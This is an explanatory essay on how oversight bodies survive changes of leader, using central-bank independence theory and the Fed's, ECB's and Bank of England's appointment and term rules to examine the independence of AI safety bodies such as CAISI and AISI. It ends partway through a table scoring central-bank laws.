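# Protecting AI Oversight Bodies from Changes of Leader: What Central Banks Teach and Where the Comparison Fails

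## What does it mean for an oversight body to depend on its leader?

In April 2026 the US government hired a director for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its small unit for testing the most capable AI models, and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later. By November CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

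An oversight body, meaning any organisation that checks the conduct of others, depends on its leader when one dismissal, appointment or resignation can change what it does. The body has survived a change of leader if it still carries out the same checks to the same standard and publishes the results as before, however bitter the fight over the appointment was. It has not survived if the checks lapse or the results go unpublished, even if it keeps its name and offices. Some dependence is intended. Elected governments appoint the heads of agencies partly so that voters can, with some delay, change what agencies do, and it would be strange to want a body that nobody could ever redirect. The important questions are how much a single change of leader can alter, and how quickly.

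Central banks are public institutions that set a currency's interest rates and often supervise banks; the American one is the Federal Reserve (the Fed). AI safety bodies are government units, with or without binding powers, that test, set standards for or regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Examples include CAISI, which was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AI companies also have safety functions, made up of the people and committees who assess risk and can delay or stop a model's training or release. In a company, the chief executive or the board holds the power over appointments that a president or minister holds in government.

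### Routes of influence

Firing the head is the most visible way to put pressure on an oversight body. To identify other ways, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries, most of them in energy, communications and transport. Its report *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) groups the points where pressure can enter under four headings: instructions from the executive, dealings with industry, staff (including heads) and budget. AI safety bodies need a slightly longer list, because much of their work is publishing findings and because other officials can often manage without these bodies.

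Whoever chooses the head of an oversight body has a large influence on what the body does. In most of the 48 cases the executive branch makes the appointment; parliament makes it in 15% of them, and only eight regulators use a search committee, according to the OECD's summary of the survey. The government tends to make its choice before the formal appointment process. Parliament may question a nominee in public, but how the government chose that person is often a "black box", in the report's phrase. The power to remove a head may influence the body even if politicians never use it. According to *Institutional Arrangements*, part of the Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation, a reference work for utility regulators, a regulator whom a president or ministry can dismiss at will has an incentive to serve politicians' short-term interests unless those politicians show extraordinary self-control.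 The body's decisions then shift without a vacancy and with little that an outsider can see.

A government can also keep the body's leader but rewrite its mandate, the statement of what the body is for. How hard that is depends on whether the mandate is set in law. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that AISI has no legislation behind it and that a political decision changed its scope within 15 months. Congress would have to pass a law to change the Fed's goals of maximum employment and price stability.

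Control over the budget is a less visible way to influence a regulator. In the OECD's survey, 88% of regulators received their budget one year at a time, which makes it easier for a government or parliament to cut the resources of a regulator whose decision it disliked. The Regulatory Review's *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators* (2022) cites OECD data showing that the budgets of over a quarter of regulators can change during the year without the legislature's approval. The OECD considers how the amount is set more important than whether the money comes from fees or taxes.

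An oversight body's staff normally outlast its leaders. Donald Kohn (2026), a former vice chair of the Fed, describes the Fed's staff as its institutional memory and says their forecasts are usually where policy discussion starts. A body loses this continuity slowly when recruitment is limited, and faster when staff are transferred. In October 2026, for example, the US administration was planning to move three senior officials from the AI centre to the White House, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

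Control over what a body publishes matters most where the body cannot give orders. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a panel to judge AI companies' answers about who controls their systems. The panel could not stop anything; it could only publish which answers hold up. If someone else could hold back its verdicts, it would lose its only power, even with its members, staff and budget in place. The proposal's test of independence is who can remove a member and who pays them. For a body that can only publish, who can delay a report seems to belong in the test too.

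Finally, a leader can leave the body alone and have its work done elsewhere. In the mid-1930s the Roosevelt administration created the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which let the Treasury trade currencies itself. A history of central bank independence from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, lists this among the measures that reduced the Fed's independence. The informal request in 2026 that CAISI's officials report to a White House office looks like a milder form of the same bypass.

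These pressures can arrive together. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016) gives the example of an election that coincides with a rise in oil prices and a change of agency head. But the OECD's work does not show which route matters most. Its survey relies on regulators' own descriptions of their arrangements, and the OECD found few attempts to isolate the effect of any one safeguard.

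### What kind of independence?

Legal independence is the protection from political direction that a statute or charter gives a body, and actual independence is how free the body is from such direction in practice. William McChesney Martin, who chaired the Fed from 1951 to 1970, kept prices fairly stable until the early 1960s. He then gave way to President Johnson's pressure for low interest rates, although his legal position had not changed.

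A regulator inside a ministry can be more independent in practice than one with a separate legal existence, as the OECD observed. Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, cautioned that the legal provisions behind most measures of independence do not necessarily translate into action. Researchers therefore also look at the turnover rate, the number of changes of a body's head divided by the years observed. This is a rough sign of independence because, although frequent changes suggest interference, a head who always obliges the government may also stay for a long time.

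Norms explain much of the difference between the law and the practice. Kohn lists several for the Fed, including that presidents appoint technically qualified people who are willing to use their own judgement, and that presidents do not dismiss officials over policy disagreements.

Oversight bodies also differ in what they are free to decide. Goal independence is freedom to choose the objective, and instrument independence is freedom to choose the means to an objective that others have set. Debelle and Fischer's example was New Zealand, where a contract with the government fixed the Reserve Bank's goals and the bank chose how to reach them. A central bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither kind of freedom. About two decades later, Debelle still held in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* that the political process should set the goal and the bank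 should decide how to pursue it. AI oversight could be divided the same way, with a legislature or a company's board deciding how much risk is acceptable and the testers deciding how to measure it. Such a body would, by design, remain open to influence through its mandate.

Removal at will is dismissal for any reason or none, as when a US president replaces a cabinet secretary, while removal for cause requires grounds the law recognises. Fed governors can be removed only for cause, which, Kohn notes, is generally understood to mean serious misconduct in office, not a disagreement over policy. This protection blocks one route of influence but leaves others open, since a head who is safe from dismissal may still lose the budget or the best staff. The Fed therefore also controls its own budget, and its governors serve long, staggered terms so that no one can replace the whole board at once.

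### The appointer and the individual

An oversight body can depend on its leader in two senses, which have different causes and partly opposed remedies. It depends on its appointer when a politician, or the chief executive in a company, can change its work by replacing its head. It depends on an individual when the quality of its work comes from the talents or convictions of the person in charge. The work can then change without anyone interfering, simply because that person retires or falls ill.

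In 1962, when the Fed's independence seemed to be working well, the economist Milton Friedman raised four objections to central bank independence. One was that it made policy depend on the personality of whoever ran the institution. According to the Hoover Institution's account, Friedman compared W. P. G. Harding, the Fed governor he held responsible for the recession of 1920–21, with Benjamin Strong, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whose judgement he credited for the Fed's success later in the 1920s. Strong died in 1928, and Friedman and Anna Schwartz, who worked with him on monetary history, believed that the great contraction of 1929–33 need not have happened if Strong had lived.

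No politician removed Strong, and no rule about tenure could have kept him in office. It is harder to say whether one man would have made so much difference. The same account also blames the disaster on flawed governance and the mistaken theory that the money supply would regulate itself, both of which would have hampered any successor. It would be odd to rest much on a counterfactual of this size.

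Long terms and removal only for cause help protect an oversight body from whoever appoints its head. But they can make the body more dependent on the head, who has years to impose personal convictions. Part of the theory behind independent central banks relies on such convictions. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed that governments appoint a "conservative" central banker, someone who minds inflation more than the public does. As Debelle and Fischer remarked, the goals of such a bank are those of the person appointed.

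Anything that makes the body rely less on one person helps here, such as a board that votes, written procedures, or staff who can argue back. In the 1950s Martin encouraged the regional Reserve banks to develop their own research as an independent input into policy. Friedman wanted to go much further and replace judgement with a rule, under which an office inside the Treasury would issue money at a steady rate. Such a rule would end both kinds of dependence, but only where someone can write down in advance what the body should do, which is hard when the job is to test models whose abilities nobody has seen before.

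Outsiders can easily mistake one kind of dependence for the other. In April 2026, the appointer fired the head of CAISI. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). This left the same vacancy, but a resignation alone does not show whether a head left under pressure or for private reasons.

### Why central banks are the usual model

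Governments have protected central banks from politics more deliberately than almost any other public institution, and economists have spent decades studying the results. By 1994 Chile, France, Mexico, New Zealand and Venezuela had all strengthened the independence of their central banks, and the Maastricht treaty required it of countries taking part in the European system. A large part of the motive was that a government facing an election is tempted to overstimulate the economy beforehand and leave the inflation for later. AI oversight plausibly has a similar problem, since delaying a model has immediate downsides and the harm that the delay prevents may never become visible.

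Kohn, himself a central banker, says the Fed's independence applies mainly to monetary policy and does not extend to its regulatory authority, which he considers more inherently political. This limits the comparison, because much of what an AI safety body does, or might do with binding powers, is closer to regulating banks than to setting interest rates.

Critics also worry that a protected body is accountable to nobody. Friedman's first objection to central bank independence, in 1962, was that unelected officials should not hold unchecked power in a liberal society. Palley (2019), in *Central Bank Independence*, argues that independence entrenches particular interests, and that a government cannot set the goals and leave the bank to carry them out neutrally. If Palley is right, separating goals from instruments does much less to resolve the worry than its supporters hope.

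The supporters concede some of this. Debelle and Fischer thought that a central bank could be too independent, and found that industrialised countries with more independent central banks had on average lost more output in recessions. Debelle later called accountability the "bedrock" of independence in a democracy. The Regulatory Review reports that, in the OECD's data, more independent regulators use more of the practices that count as good accountability. But a regulator can hold consultations and publish reports without anyone being able to correct its mistakes. Distance from politicians also doesn't protect it from capture, which is control by those it oversees.

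For a small body, the objection can be more practical. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. ABC News cites the argument that bringing the centre's officials closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. On that view, neglect is a greater risk to the centre than interference.

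## Why do governments give central banks independence?

Many governments made their central banks independent in the 1990s, even though this meant giving up control of interest rates, a useful power before an election. They were reacting to the high inflation of the previous two decades, and economists had by then explained why even well-meaning governments kept causing it.

### The Fed before the theory

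During the Second World War the Fed held down interest rates on government debt so that the Treasury could borrow cheaply, and the Treasury wanted this to continue after the war. By early 1951 the Korean War was pushing up prices, and Fed officials were openly disputing the policy with President Truman's administration. The Treasury–Fed Accord of March 1951 ended the dispute by letting the Fed set rates with inflation in mind. The Accord was an agreement between the two agencies and did not rest on a new statute. William McChesney Martin, who had negotiated for the Treasury, became chair of the Fed within weeks. Kohn says threats to the Fed's independence in 2026 are at levels not seen since the Accord.

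Despite the Accord, Richard Nixon put substantial pressure behind the scenes on Arthur Burns, the economist he had made Fed chair in 1970, as Kohn recounts. Nixon wanted low interest rates before the 1972 election. Monetary policy was loose that year, Nixon won, and by 1974 US inflation was above 10%. It is hard to say how much of the inflation Burns caused. Oil prices jumped in 1973–74, and Nixon's price controls had delayed some inflation. Inflation was also high in countries where Burns did not set policy. Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, recalls that it went above 20% in both Britain and Japan at some point in the 1970s.

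One reason to make a central bank independent is that politicians may want something different from what is good for the public, as when a president pressures a central banker before an election. The theory that economists developed from the late 1970s gives a less obvious reason, which applies even without such a conflict.

### The time-inconsistency argument

Time inconsistency is the situation in which the policy that is best to promise is no longer the one a government wants to carry out when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated it with a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, and the government announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. If people believed this, they would stay away. But they can work out that once the houses exist, the government will prefer to protect them, so they build,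 and the army's engineers follow with the levees. (A government that has promised to block dangerous AI models may be tempted in a similar way once a company has spent billions on one, though the likeness has limits.)

Inflation can work the same way. Workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and output rises for a while. So a government that promised stable prices has a reason to break the promise as soon as the wage agreements are signed. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, used this to explain why inflation was persistently too high. They and Kydland and Prescott wrote the argument in terms of unemployment, but it is slightly easier to follow with output. The government tries to minimise this loss:

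L = ½π² + ½λ(a(π − πᵉ) − k)²

- π is inflation, measured from the best rate, which is taken to be zero.
- πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they set wages.
- a is the extra output that each point of surprise inflation produces, so a(π − πᵉ) is output relative to its normal level.
- k is how far above normal the government would like output to be. Barro and Gordon's reason for a positive k is that income taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment below its efficient level.
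- λ is the weight the government puts on missing its output goal, relative to the weight it puts on inflation.

By the time the government acts, πᵉ is fixed. A little more inflation raises the first term at the rate π. It changes the second at the rate λa(a(π − πᵉ) − k), which is negative as long as output is short of the goal. The government's best choice is where the two cancel out:

π + λa(a(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0

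People understand the government's problem and can solve it too. When they predict correctly, π equals πᵉ, the surprise disappears, and what remains is

π = λak

This is the inflation bias. Output is at its normal level, so the inflation has brought no benefit. With a = 1, k = 4 and λ = 0.5, the bias is 2 percentage points of needless inflation a year. The table shows how the government arrives at this result.

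| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government chooses | Output relative to normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1.33 | +1.33 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The government does best if people believe its promise of zero inflation and it then breaks that promise, so people don't believe it. If they expect 2% inflation and the government keeps its promise anyway, wages are too high, output falls 2 points below normal, and the loss is larger than if the government had delivered the 2% they expected.

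Kydland and Prescott say that the policymakers in their model are not "stupid or evil". The problem is that nothing makes tomorrow's policymaker consider how expectations of tomorrow's policy affect what people do today. As a remedy, they proposed simple rules rather than an independent central bank. They suggested that Congress might pass these rules with a two-year delay before they took effect, so that nobody could surprise people by changing a rule. Joachim Nagel (2026), the president of the German central bank, observed in *Central Bank Independence – Why It Matters* that neither Kydland and Prescott nor Barro and Gordon set out to make the case for independence.

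Concern for its reputation might also keep a government to its word. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) explores this possibility further. In the example, cheating reduces the government's loss by 1.33 this year, but raises it by 2 in every later year if people then expect 2% inflation permanently. A patient government would keep its word, but one that counts next year's losses at less than 40% of this year's would not, and politicians close to an election may well be that impatient. Reputation also stops restraining the government if the final year is known in advance. The government has no reputation to protect in that year, so people expect it to cheat, which removes its reason for restraint in the year before, and so on back to the start.

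### Rogoff's appointee

Barro and Gordon mentioned in a footnote that results might improve if the policymaker's preferences differed from society's. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, developed this idea into a proposal for a "conservative" central banker, meaning one with a lower λ than the public's.

If the appointee has a λ of 0.1, the bias is 0.1 × 1 × 4, or 0.4 points instead of 2. The loss, calculated with the public's own λ of 0.5, falls from 6 to 4.08, almost as low as under a promise that everyone believes. The appointee has to be free to ignore the government, because the government will still want a surprise once wages are set. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, presented in 1986, Rogoff expected Congress to complain that such a banker kept interest rates too high, but to reappoint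 the banker anyway because reappointment would keep next year's expectations low.

This relies on recognising the right person. The economist Matthew Canzoneri objected that the public can never be certain what a central banker wants. Rogoff replied that the public doesn't need certainty, because a candidate's career, past statements and even friendships with other bankers all give some evidence of what they want.

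The bigger weakness is that the lower bias depends on one person staying in office. If the appointee's successor has the government's λ of 0.5, the bias goes back to 2 points, even though nobody has changed the bank's statute, mandate or budget. It also goes back quickly because, as Kydland and Prescott stressed, a change of administration can affect expectations immediately. People setting wages may therefore react to the appointment itself, before prices rise.

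In this model, the threat of replacing the central banker can do harm even if the government never acts on it. Suppose that when people set wages, they think there is a 50% chance that the government will install someone who shares its views before the bank sets policy for the year. They will expect inflation of about 1.1%. If the conservative banker stays, inflation turns out to be about 0.5%, and output falls 0.6 points below normal because people set wages expecting higher inflation. The threat causes this loss, but the public will probably blame the banker.

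Rogoff's appointee also has a drawback while in office, which is a weaker response to shocks that reduce output. Suppose a rise in oil prices takes 3 points off output after wages are set. A banker with the public's λ would let inflation rise by an extra point, which would limit the fall in output to 2 points. The conservative banker would allow less than 0.3 points of extra inflation, and output would fall by 2.7 points. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal appointee puts a large but finite weight on inflation. Someone who cared only about inflation would let output fall by the full 3 points, and might refuse to allow extra inflation even during a war.

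*Optimal contracts and inflation targets revisited*, a 2024 working paper from Sweden's central bank, starts from the observation that expected inflation can be too low as well as too high. An appointee chosen for disliking inflation does not obviously help when expected inflation is too low.

### Walsh's contract

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed changing the incentives of the job instead of looking for an unusual person to do it. The government would tie the central banker's rewards to the inflation that actually occurs. In the example, suppose that whoever heads the bank suffers a penalty of 2 for each point of inflation, on top of the loss they already feel. Their best choice now satisfies

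π + λa(a(π − πᵉ) − k) + 2 = 0

When people predict inflation correctly, it equals λak − 2, which is zero. The banker still has a λ of 0.5, so responds to the oil shock as the public would want, with 1 point of extra inflation. The bias is gone and, unlike with Rogoff's appointee, the economy is still as well protected against shocks.

A contract like this gives a government much less to gain from installing a loyalist. The new head may share all of the government's views about output, but faces the same penalty and delivers the same zero inflation. In this simple form, the penalty doesn't suit every banker, and a conservative one with a λ of 0.1 would push inflation down to −1.6%. But a government that replaces the head to get looser policy will presumably choose someone who shares its views, and the penalty was designed for such a person.

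Governments rarely pay central bankers by results, but an inflation target can have the same effect. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (Svensson, 1997) showed that the right target is the best inflation rate minus the inflation bias. In the example, the government would tell the bank to aim for −2%, and the bank, tempted to let inflation run higher, would end up at zero. The bank would miss its target every year by design, which might be hard to explain to a parliament. The target is also equivalent to Walsh's contract only if a shortfall in output this year does not carry over into the next.

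*Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (Walsh, 1995) describes New Zealand's agreement with its central bank as the closest thing to such a contract in practice. The agreement had defined procedures for setting short-run targets and a system for holding the bank to account, but had not yet faced a real test. European reformers had concentrated on keeping politicians out and had paid less attention to the central bankers' own incentives.

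### Who holds the government to it?

The government has to enforce any contract with a central banker, and McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, saw this as a basic flaw. He wrote that such contracts do not overcome the inconsistency but "merely relocate it". In the example, once people have set wages expecting no inflation, the government would rather have 1.33% inflation than zero. It has no wish to punish a banker who provides it, and some reason to remove one who refuses. If people foresee this, they expect 2% again and the contract has achieved nothing.

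The objection applies equally to Rogoff's appointee. Rogoff later recalled that referees of his 1985 paper called an independent central bank a "superficial veil" that the government could strip away whenever convenient. Friedman had made a similar point from history in 1962, observing that supposedly independent central banks had almost always given way when they came into serious conflict with their governments, as in wartime.

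Rogoff answered in his 1986 paper that revoking a bank's independence takes time. Surprise inflation has only a short-term effect, because people soon revise their wages and contracts, so even a short-term commitment is useful. In the United States, changing the law requires committee hearings and debate. Surprise inflation also benefits debtors at the expense of creditors, so someone will usually have a reason to use every available procedure to stall. By the time a new law passes, people have seen it coming, and little surprise is left to exploit. Rogoff admitted that the "veil" objection could not be dismissed lightly and that economists had no satisfactory theory of how legislatures commit themselves.

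This answer seems good where the government has to change a statute, but weaker where it only has to replace a person. Repealing a central bank's charter might take a year, but dismissing its head might take an afternoon if the law allows removal at will. In Rogoff's model, that dismissal is enough to restore the full inflation bias. A country relying on a conservative banker therefore has to make both dismissal and repeal slow. A target written into law is more secure because a new head inherits it, but only if ministers can't waive it.

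McCallum also doubted that the bias was inevitable. He argued that a central bank without any binding commitment could still keep average inflation low while responding to recessions, because responding to recessions doesn't require higher average inflation. Mervyn King, then chief economist of the Bank of England, reached the same conclusion by assuming that central banks have no desire to push output above normal, which makes both k and the bias zero (McCallum 1996). Barro and Gordon had already written that a policymaker who chooses less inflation than the model predicts cannot be pursuing the objective the model assumes. That is true of the model, but real central bankers may have other objectives. If so, low inflation depends a good deal on how a bank's leaders understand their job, and a new leader may understand it differently.

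Governments acted before economists had settled the matter. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004) reports that reformers in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew extensively on this research, as did discussions about the design of the European Central Bank. The reforms typically increased the banks' instrument independence and made price stability the main goal. *The fallacies of central bank independence* (Forder, 2022), a critical account, treats the Bank of England Act 1998 as the practical end of an "extraordinarily rapid global revolution". Rogoff says that very few countries had a meaningfully independent central bank in 1985, and that 45 countries still had inflation above 40% in 1992. He gives independence most of the credit for the fall in inflation that followed, though the statistical evidence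 is more mixed.

It is less clear that politicians acted for the reasons the theory gives. In Rogoff's argument, a government that cares about the public's welfare chooses the central banker. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) instead assume a government that cares about re-election, and ask whether it would still appoint someone tough on inflation. They raise the possibility that the wave of reforms came instead from a coincidence of historical circumstances. If so, later politicians may see little reason to keep the independence their predecessors granted.

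## How do appointment rules and term lengths limit what one leader can change?

In the early 1980s, the Fed's fight against inflation seemed to depend on the personal credibility of its chair, Paul Volcker. Christopher Waller, now a Fed governor, began studying central banks at that time. In *Thank you, John*, Waller (2025) recalls wondering whether a central bank has to rebuild its credibility whenever such a person leaves. Central banks mostly deal with this by giving decisions to a committee whose members leave at different times. How well this works depends on how quickly one appointer can replace a majority of the committee.

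### The Fed's fourteen-year terms

The Fed's Board of Governors has seven members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and one 14-year term ends on 31 January of every even-numbered year. With seven seats, one opening every two years requires 14-year terms. Congress wanted this spacing from the start, according to a history that Nelson (2026) quotes, and it lengthened the terms to 12 years in 1933 and 14 in 1935 as the board grew. The 1935 law also removed the Treasury secretary from the board.

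In May 2026, the schedule looked like this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026), a report by Congress's own research staff:

| Governor | Term ends in January | President who made the latest appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Jerome Powell | 2028 | Obama |
| Christopher Waller | 2030 | Trump |
| Michael Barr | 2032 | Biden |
| Michelle Bowman | 2034 | Trump |
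| Philip Jefferson | 2036 | Biden |
| Lisa Cook | 2038 | Biden |
| Kevin Warsh | 2040 | Trump |

Each seat's term dates stay the same no matter who holds it. If a governor leaves early, the replacement serves only the rest of that term and may then receive a full one. Nobody can have a second full term. If a term ends before a successor is ready, the governor can stay on, and the president can't install an acting governor in the meantime.

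The chair serves a separate four-year term and must also be a governor. Warsh's term as chair runs until May 2030, so a president who takes office in January 2029 will have him as chair for the first 16 months. In June 2026, in a case about President Trump's attempt to remove Cook, the Supreme Court upheld the governors' protection from removal without cause. It added that a governor must get notice and a hearing before being removed.

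The governors share control of interest rates with the regional Reserve Banks. They hold seven of the 12 votes on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), and the presidents of the 12 Reserve Banks share the other five, mostly in rotation. Each Reserve Bank has nine directors, six chosen by local commercial banks and three by the Board of Governors. Six of the nine, including the Board's three, are supposed to represent the public, and these six pick the bank's president, subject to the Board's approval. Waller (2011) points out in *Independence + Accountability* that 12 of the Fed's 19 policymakers are therefore not political appointees. A US president who has appointed four governors controls the board, but those appointees hold only four of the FOMC's 12 votes.

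This second route is vulnerable because the Reserve Bank presidents' five-year terms all end together, in February of years ending in 1 and 6. A majority of governors could in principle refuse to approve the whole group at once, and the governors' own staggered terms do not prevent that.

### How many seats does one president fill?

If a board has n seats and each term lasts T years, then ny/T terms expire in y years. The Fed's board has seven seats with 14-year terms, so two terms expire during a four-year presidency (7 × 4/14 = 2).

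The share of the board that turns over, y/T, does not depend on the number of seats. A four-year president would also have a 29% chance of appointing a single head with a 14-year term, but would replace either all of the leadership or none of it. A board's membership changes slowly and fairly predictably.

Even if every governor served a full 14-year term, a president who served eight years would fill four of the seven seats, a majority. But governors rarely stay that long. Their average tenure since 1936 is 6.8 years, according to the Congressional Research Service. At that rate, a president would fill about four seats in a single four-year term (7 × 4/6.8 ≈ 4.1).

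That figure is slightly too high because it assumes that each seat is filled as soon as it opens, and the board has had as many as four vacancies at once. The Congressional Research Service's lists show that presidents filled an open seat 78 times in about 90 years, or 3.5 times per four-year term, not counting the seven people who formed the new board in 1936. So a one-term president has a roughly even chance of appointing a majority. Trump in his first term and Biden each appointed four new governors, and George H. W. Bush appointed three. Gerald Ford had appointed five of the seven sitting governors within two years of taking office.

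*What if Another Federal Reserve Board Vacancy Opens Before 2017* (2015), from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, gives some reasons for the short stays. Most governors inherit part of someone else's term, and many are professors who would lose tenure if they left their universities for more than two or three years. The board's protection can therefore shrink by half without anyone pressuring governors to leave.

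A president who fills four seats can change much more than one who fills three. Suppose the seven governors alone set the interest rate by majority vote, and they prefer rates of 3, 3.25, 3.5, 3.75, 4, 4.25 and 4.5%. The vote settles on the middle rate, 3.75%. Then a new president who wants 1% appoints people who agree.

| Governors replaced | Resulting interest rate |
|---|---|
| The two who want the lowest rates | 3.75% |
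| The two who want the highest rates | 3.25% |
| The three who want the highest rates | 3% |
| Any four | 1% |

The first three appointments together move the rate by at most three-quarters of a point, and the fourth moves it by two points or more. The real FOMC is less fragile because Reserve Bank presidents also vote. But a board without such outside members would go from well protected to unprotected with a single resignation.

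Governors can also choose when to resign. The legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown has argued that long terms give them a strong incentive to leave under a president who will appoint a sympathetic successor, as Supreme Court justices are often urged to do. The formula assumes that departures are spread evenly over time. If governors instead time them politically, a president they like will fill more seats than average and one they dislike will fill fewer. Conti-Brown (2020) also argues in *The Problem of Federal Reserve Governance* that the board has atrophied compared with the one Congress designed.

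### The European Central Bank and the Bank of England

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. Its president and the five other members of its Executive Board serve non-renewable eight-year terms. The leaders of the EU's member states appoint them by qualified majority, so no government can fill a seat alone. The six sit on the Governing Council with the heads of the euro countries' national central banks, whom each country appoints by its own rules for at least five years. A newly elected government in one country may therefore get to choose one of the council's more than 25 members. All this is in a treaty that the member states can change only unanimously.

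Only the EU's Court of Justice can dismiss a member of the ECB's Executive Board, and only at the ECB's request, if the member can no longer do the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. Governors of national central banks are slightly less protected. Their own country can remove them on the same grounds, but they or the ECB can then challenge the decision in the same court.

In February 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption bureau arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the country's central bank, on suspicion of bribery, then released him on condition that he stayed away from his duties. Latvia argued that this was a temporary measure in a criminal case and that he was still governor. Rimšēvičs and the ECB both sued. In February 2019, the Court of Justice held that barring a governor from his work counts as removing him, since a government could otherwise get around the limits on dismissal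 by calling a dismissal a suspension. It annulled the ban because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence of misconduct. The court did not decide whether he was guilty, and the criminal case continued.

The protection worked, but it took a year, and Rimšēvičs's term ended that December. When a head's term is short, a court that takes a year to reinstate them may be of little use unless it can also keep them in office while the case is pending, as American courts did for Cook.

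The ECB's terms also show a drawback of giving every appointee a full term. Sabine Lautenschläger resigned from the Executive Board in 2019, more than two years early, and her successor received a new eight-year term instead of the rest of hers. Partly because of this, three of the board's six terms were set to end within about seven months of each other in 2027. The Fed's calendar keeps its openings evenly spaced but leaves many governors with short terms. A board can't fully avoid both problems if people are free to resign.

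The Bank of England relies much less on slow turnover. Its Monetary Policy Committee has nine members. The government chooses the governor for a single eight-year term and three deputy governors for five-year terms. The chancellor, who heads the Treasury, appoints four outside experts for three years each. The governor appoints the ninth member after consulting the chancellor. On average, about 2.1 of the government-controlled terms end each year (1/8 + 3/5 + 4/3), so a new government can fill or renew a majority of the committee's seats in roughly two and a half years. A parliamentary committee questions the appointees but can't veto them.

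The British rules on dismissal are stricter. The bank itself has to start the process, the chancellor has to consent, and the grounds include long absence, bankruptcy and being unfit for the work. A British government can reshape the committee fairly quickly by waiting for members' terms to end, but it can't dismiss a member over a vote. This arrangement has lasted since 1998, which suggests that a committee can have frequent appointments and still be quite independent, at least where governments have not tried hard to appoint loyalists.

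### How long should a term be?

Waller built on work by the economist Alberto Alesina, who considered two parties with different views on inflation. Suppose one would choose 4% and the other 1%, each has an even chance of winning the next election, and people must agree wages before the vote. They will expect 2.5% inflation. Whoever wins, inflation will then be 1.5 points above or below what they expected, which causes a small boom or a small recession. If the central banker's term runs past the election, people know who will set policy, so this surprise does not occur.

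This suggests very long terms, but Waller and Walsh (1996), in *Central-Bank Independence, Economic Behavior, and Optimal Term Lengths*, identified a cost. The public's preferences can change permanently, and a central banker in the middle of a long term will continue to act on the old ones. A simplified calculation (not the model in their paper) shows the trade-off. Let s be the cost of the surprise each time a new head is appointed, and let d be the rate at which the head's policy becomes more costly as the public's views move away from it. With terms of T years, the average cost per year is

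s/T + dT/2

The first part falls as terms get longer and the second part rises. The total is smallest when

T = √(2s/d)

If s is 8 and d is 0.25, the best term is eight years. If the public's views change four times as fast, it falls to four years. The technology and public opinion are both changing quickly in AI oversight, so the best term seems shorter than a central bank's. But surprises may also do more harm, which would favour longer terms, and nobody has measured either s or d for AI.

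Waller and Walsh also found that the best term is longer if the central banker is conservative in Rogoff's sense. A comment on *Central-Bank Independence, Economic Behavior, and Optimal Term Lengths* argued that theory should work out the choice of person and the term together, since a government chooses both. It found that with an inflation target or a contract like Walsh's, the ideal appointee shares the public's preferences whatever the term length, and a long term can still be best.

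A board reduces the drawback of long terms because some of its members are always recent appointees. In Waller's model, election winners appoint members to long, staggered terms and nobody can remove them. Voters influence policy through the appointments, and the members appointed earlier limit how far it moves after any one election. He found that this arrangement left society better off than having policy change completely with each government. *Appointing the Median Voter of a Policy Board*, a Cleveland Fed working paper, describes the downside of delegation more harshly, saying that central bankers provide certainty by behaving "like a benevolent dictator".

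Whether a term is renewable may matter as much as its length. A head who wants another term has a reason to weigh the appointer's opinion of each decision, especially near the end of the current term. A ban on reappointment removes that incentive. Waller argued in 2011 that long terms free the Fed's governors from worrying about reappointment and make them more answerable for their promises, since they will probably still be in office when the time comes to keep them.

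Fed officials still have some incentive to please the president. The chair needs reappointment every four years, and a governor serving the rest of someone else's term may hope for a full one. Any of them may also hope for a different job from the same president. Lael Brainard went from being the Fed's vice chair to running the White House's National Economic Council over a single weekend. Her move doesn't show that she shaped her votes to get the job, but a ban on reappointment does nothing to stop an official from doing so. A ban also leaves the head of an agency with less to gain from doing the job well.

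### Putting numbers on the rules

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the laws of central banks in up to 72 countries on 16 items. Each item runs from 0, the least independent, to 1. Four of them concern the bank's chief executive:

| Item | Scores |
|---|---|
| Length of term | Over 8 years 1; 6 to 8 years 0.75; 5 years 0.5; 4 years 0.25; under 4 years, or as long as the appointer likes, 0 |
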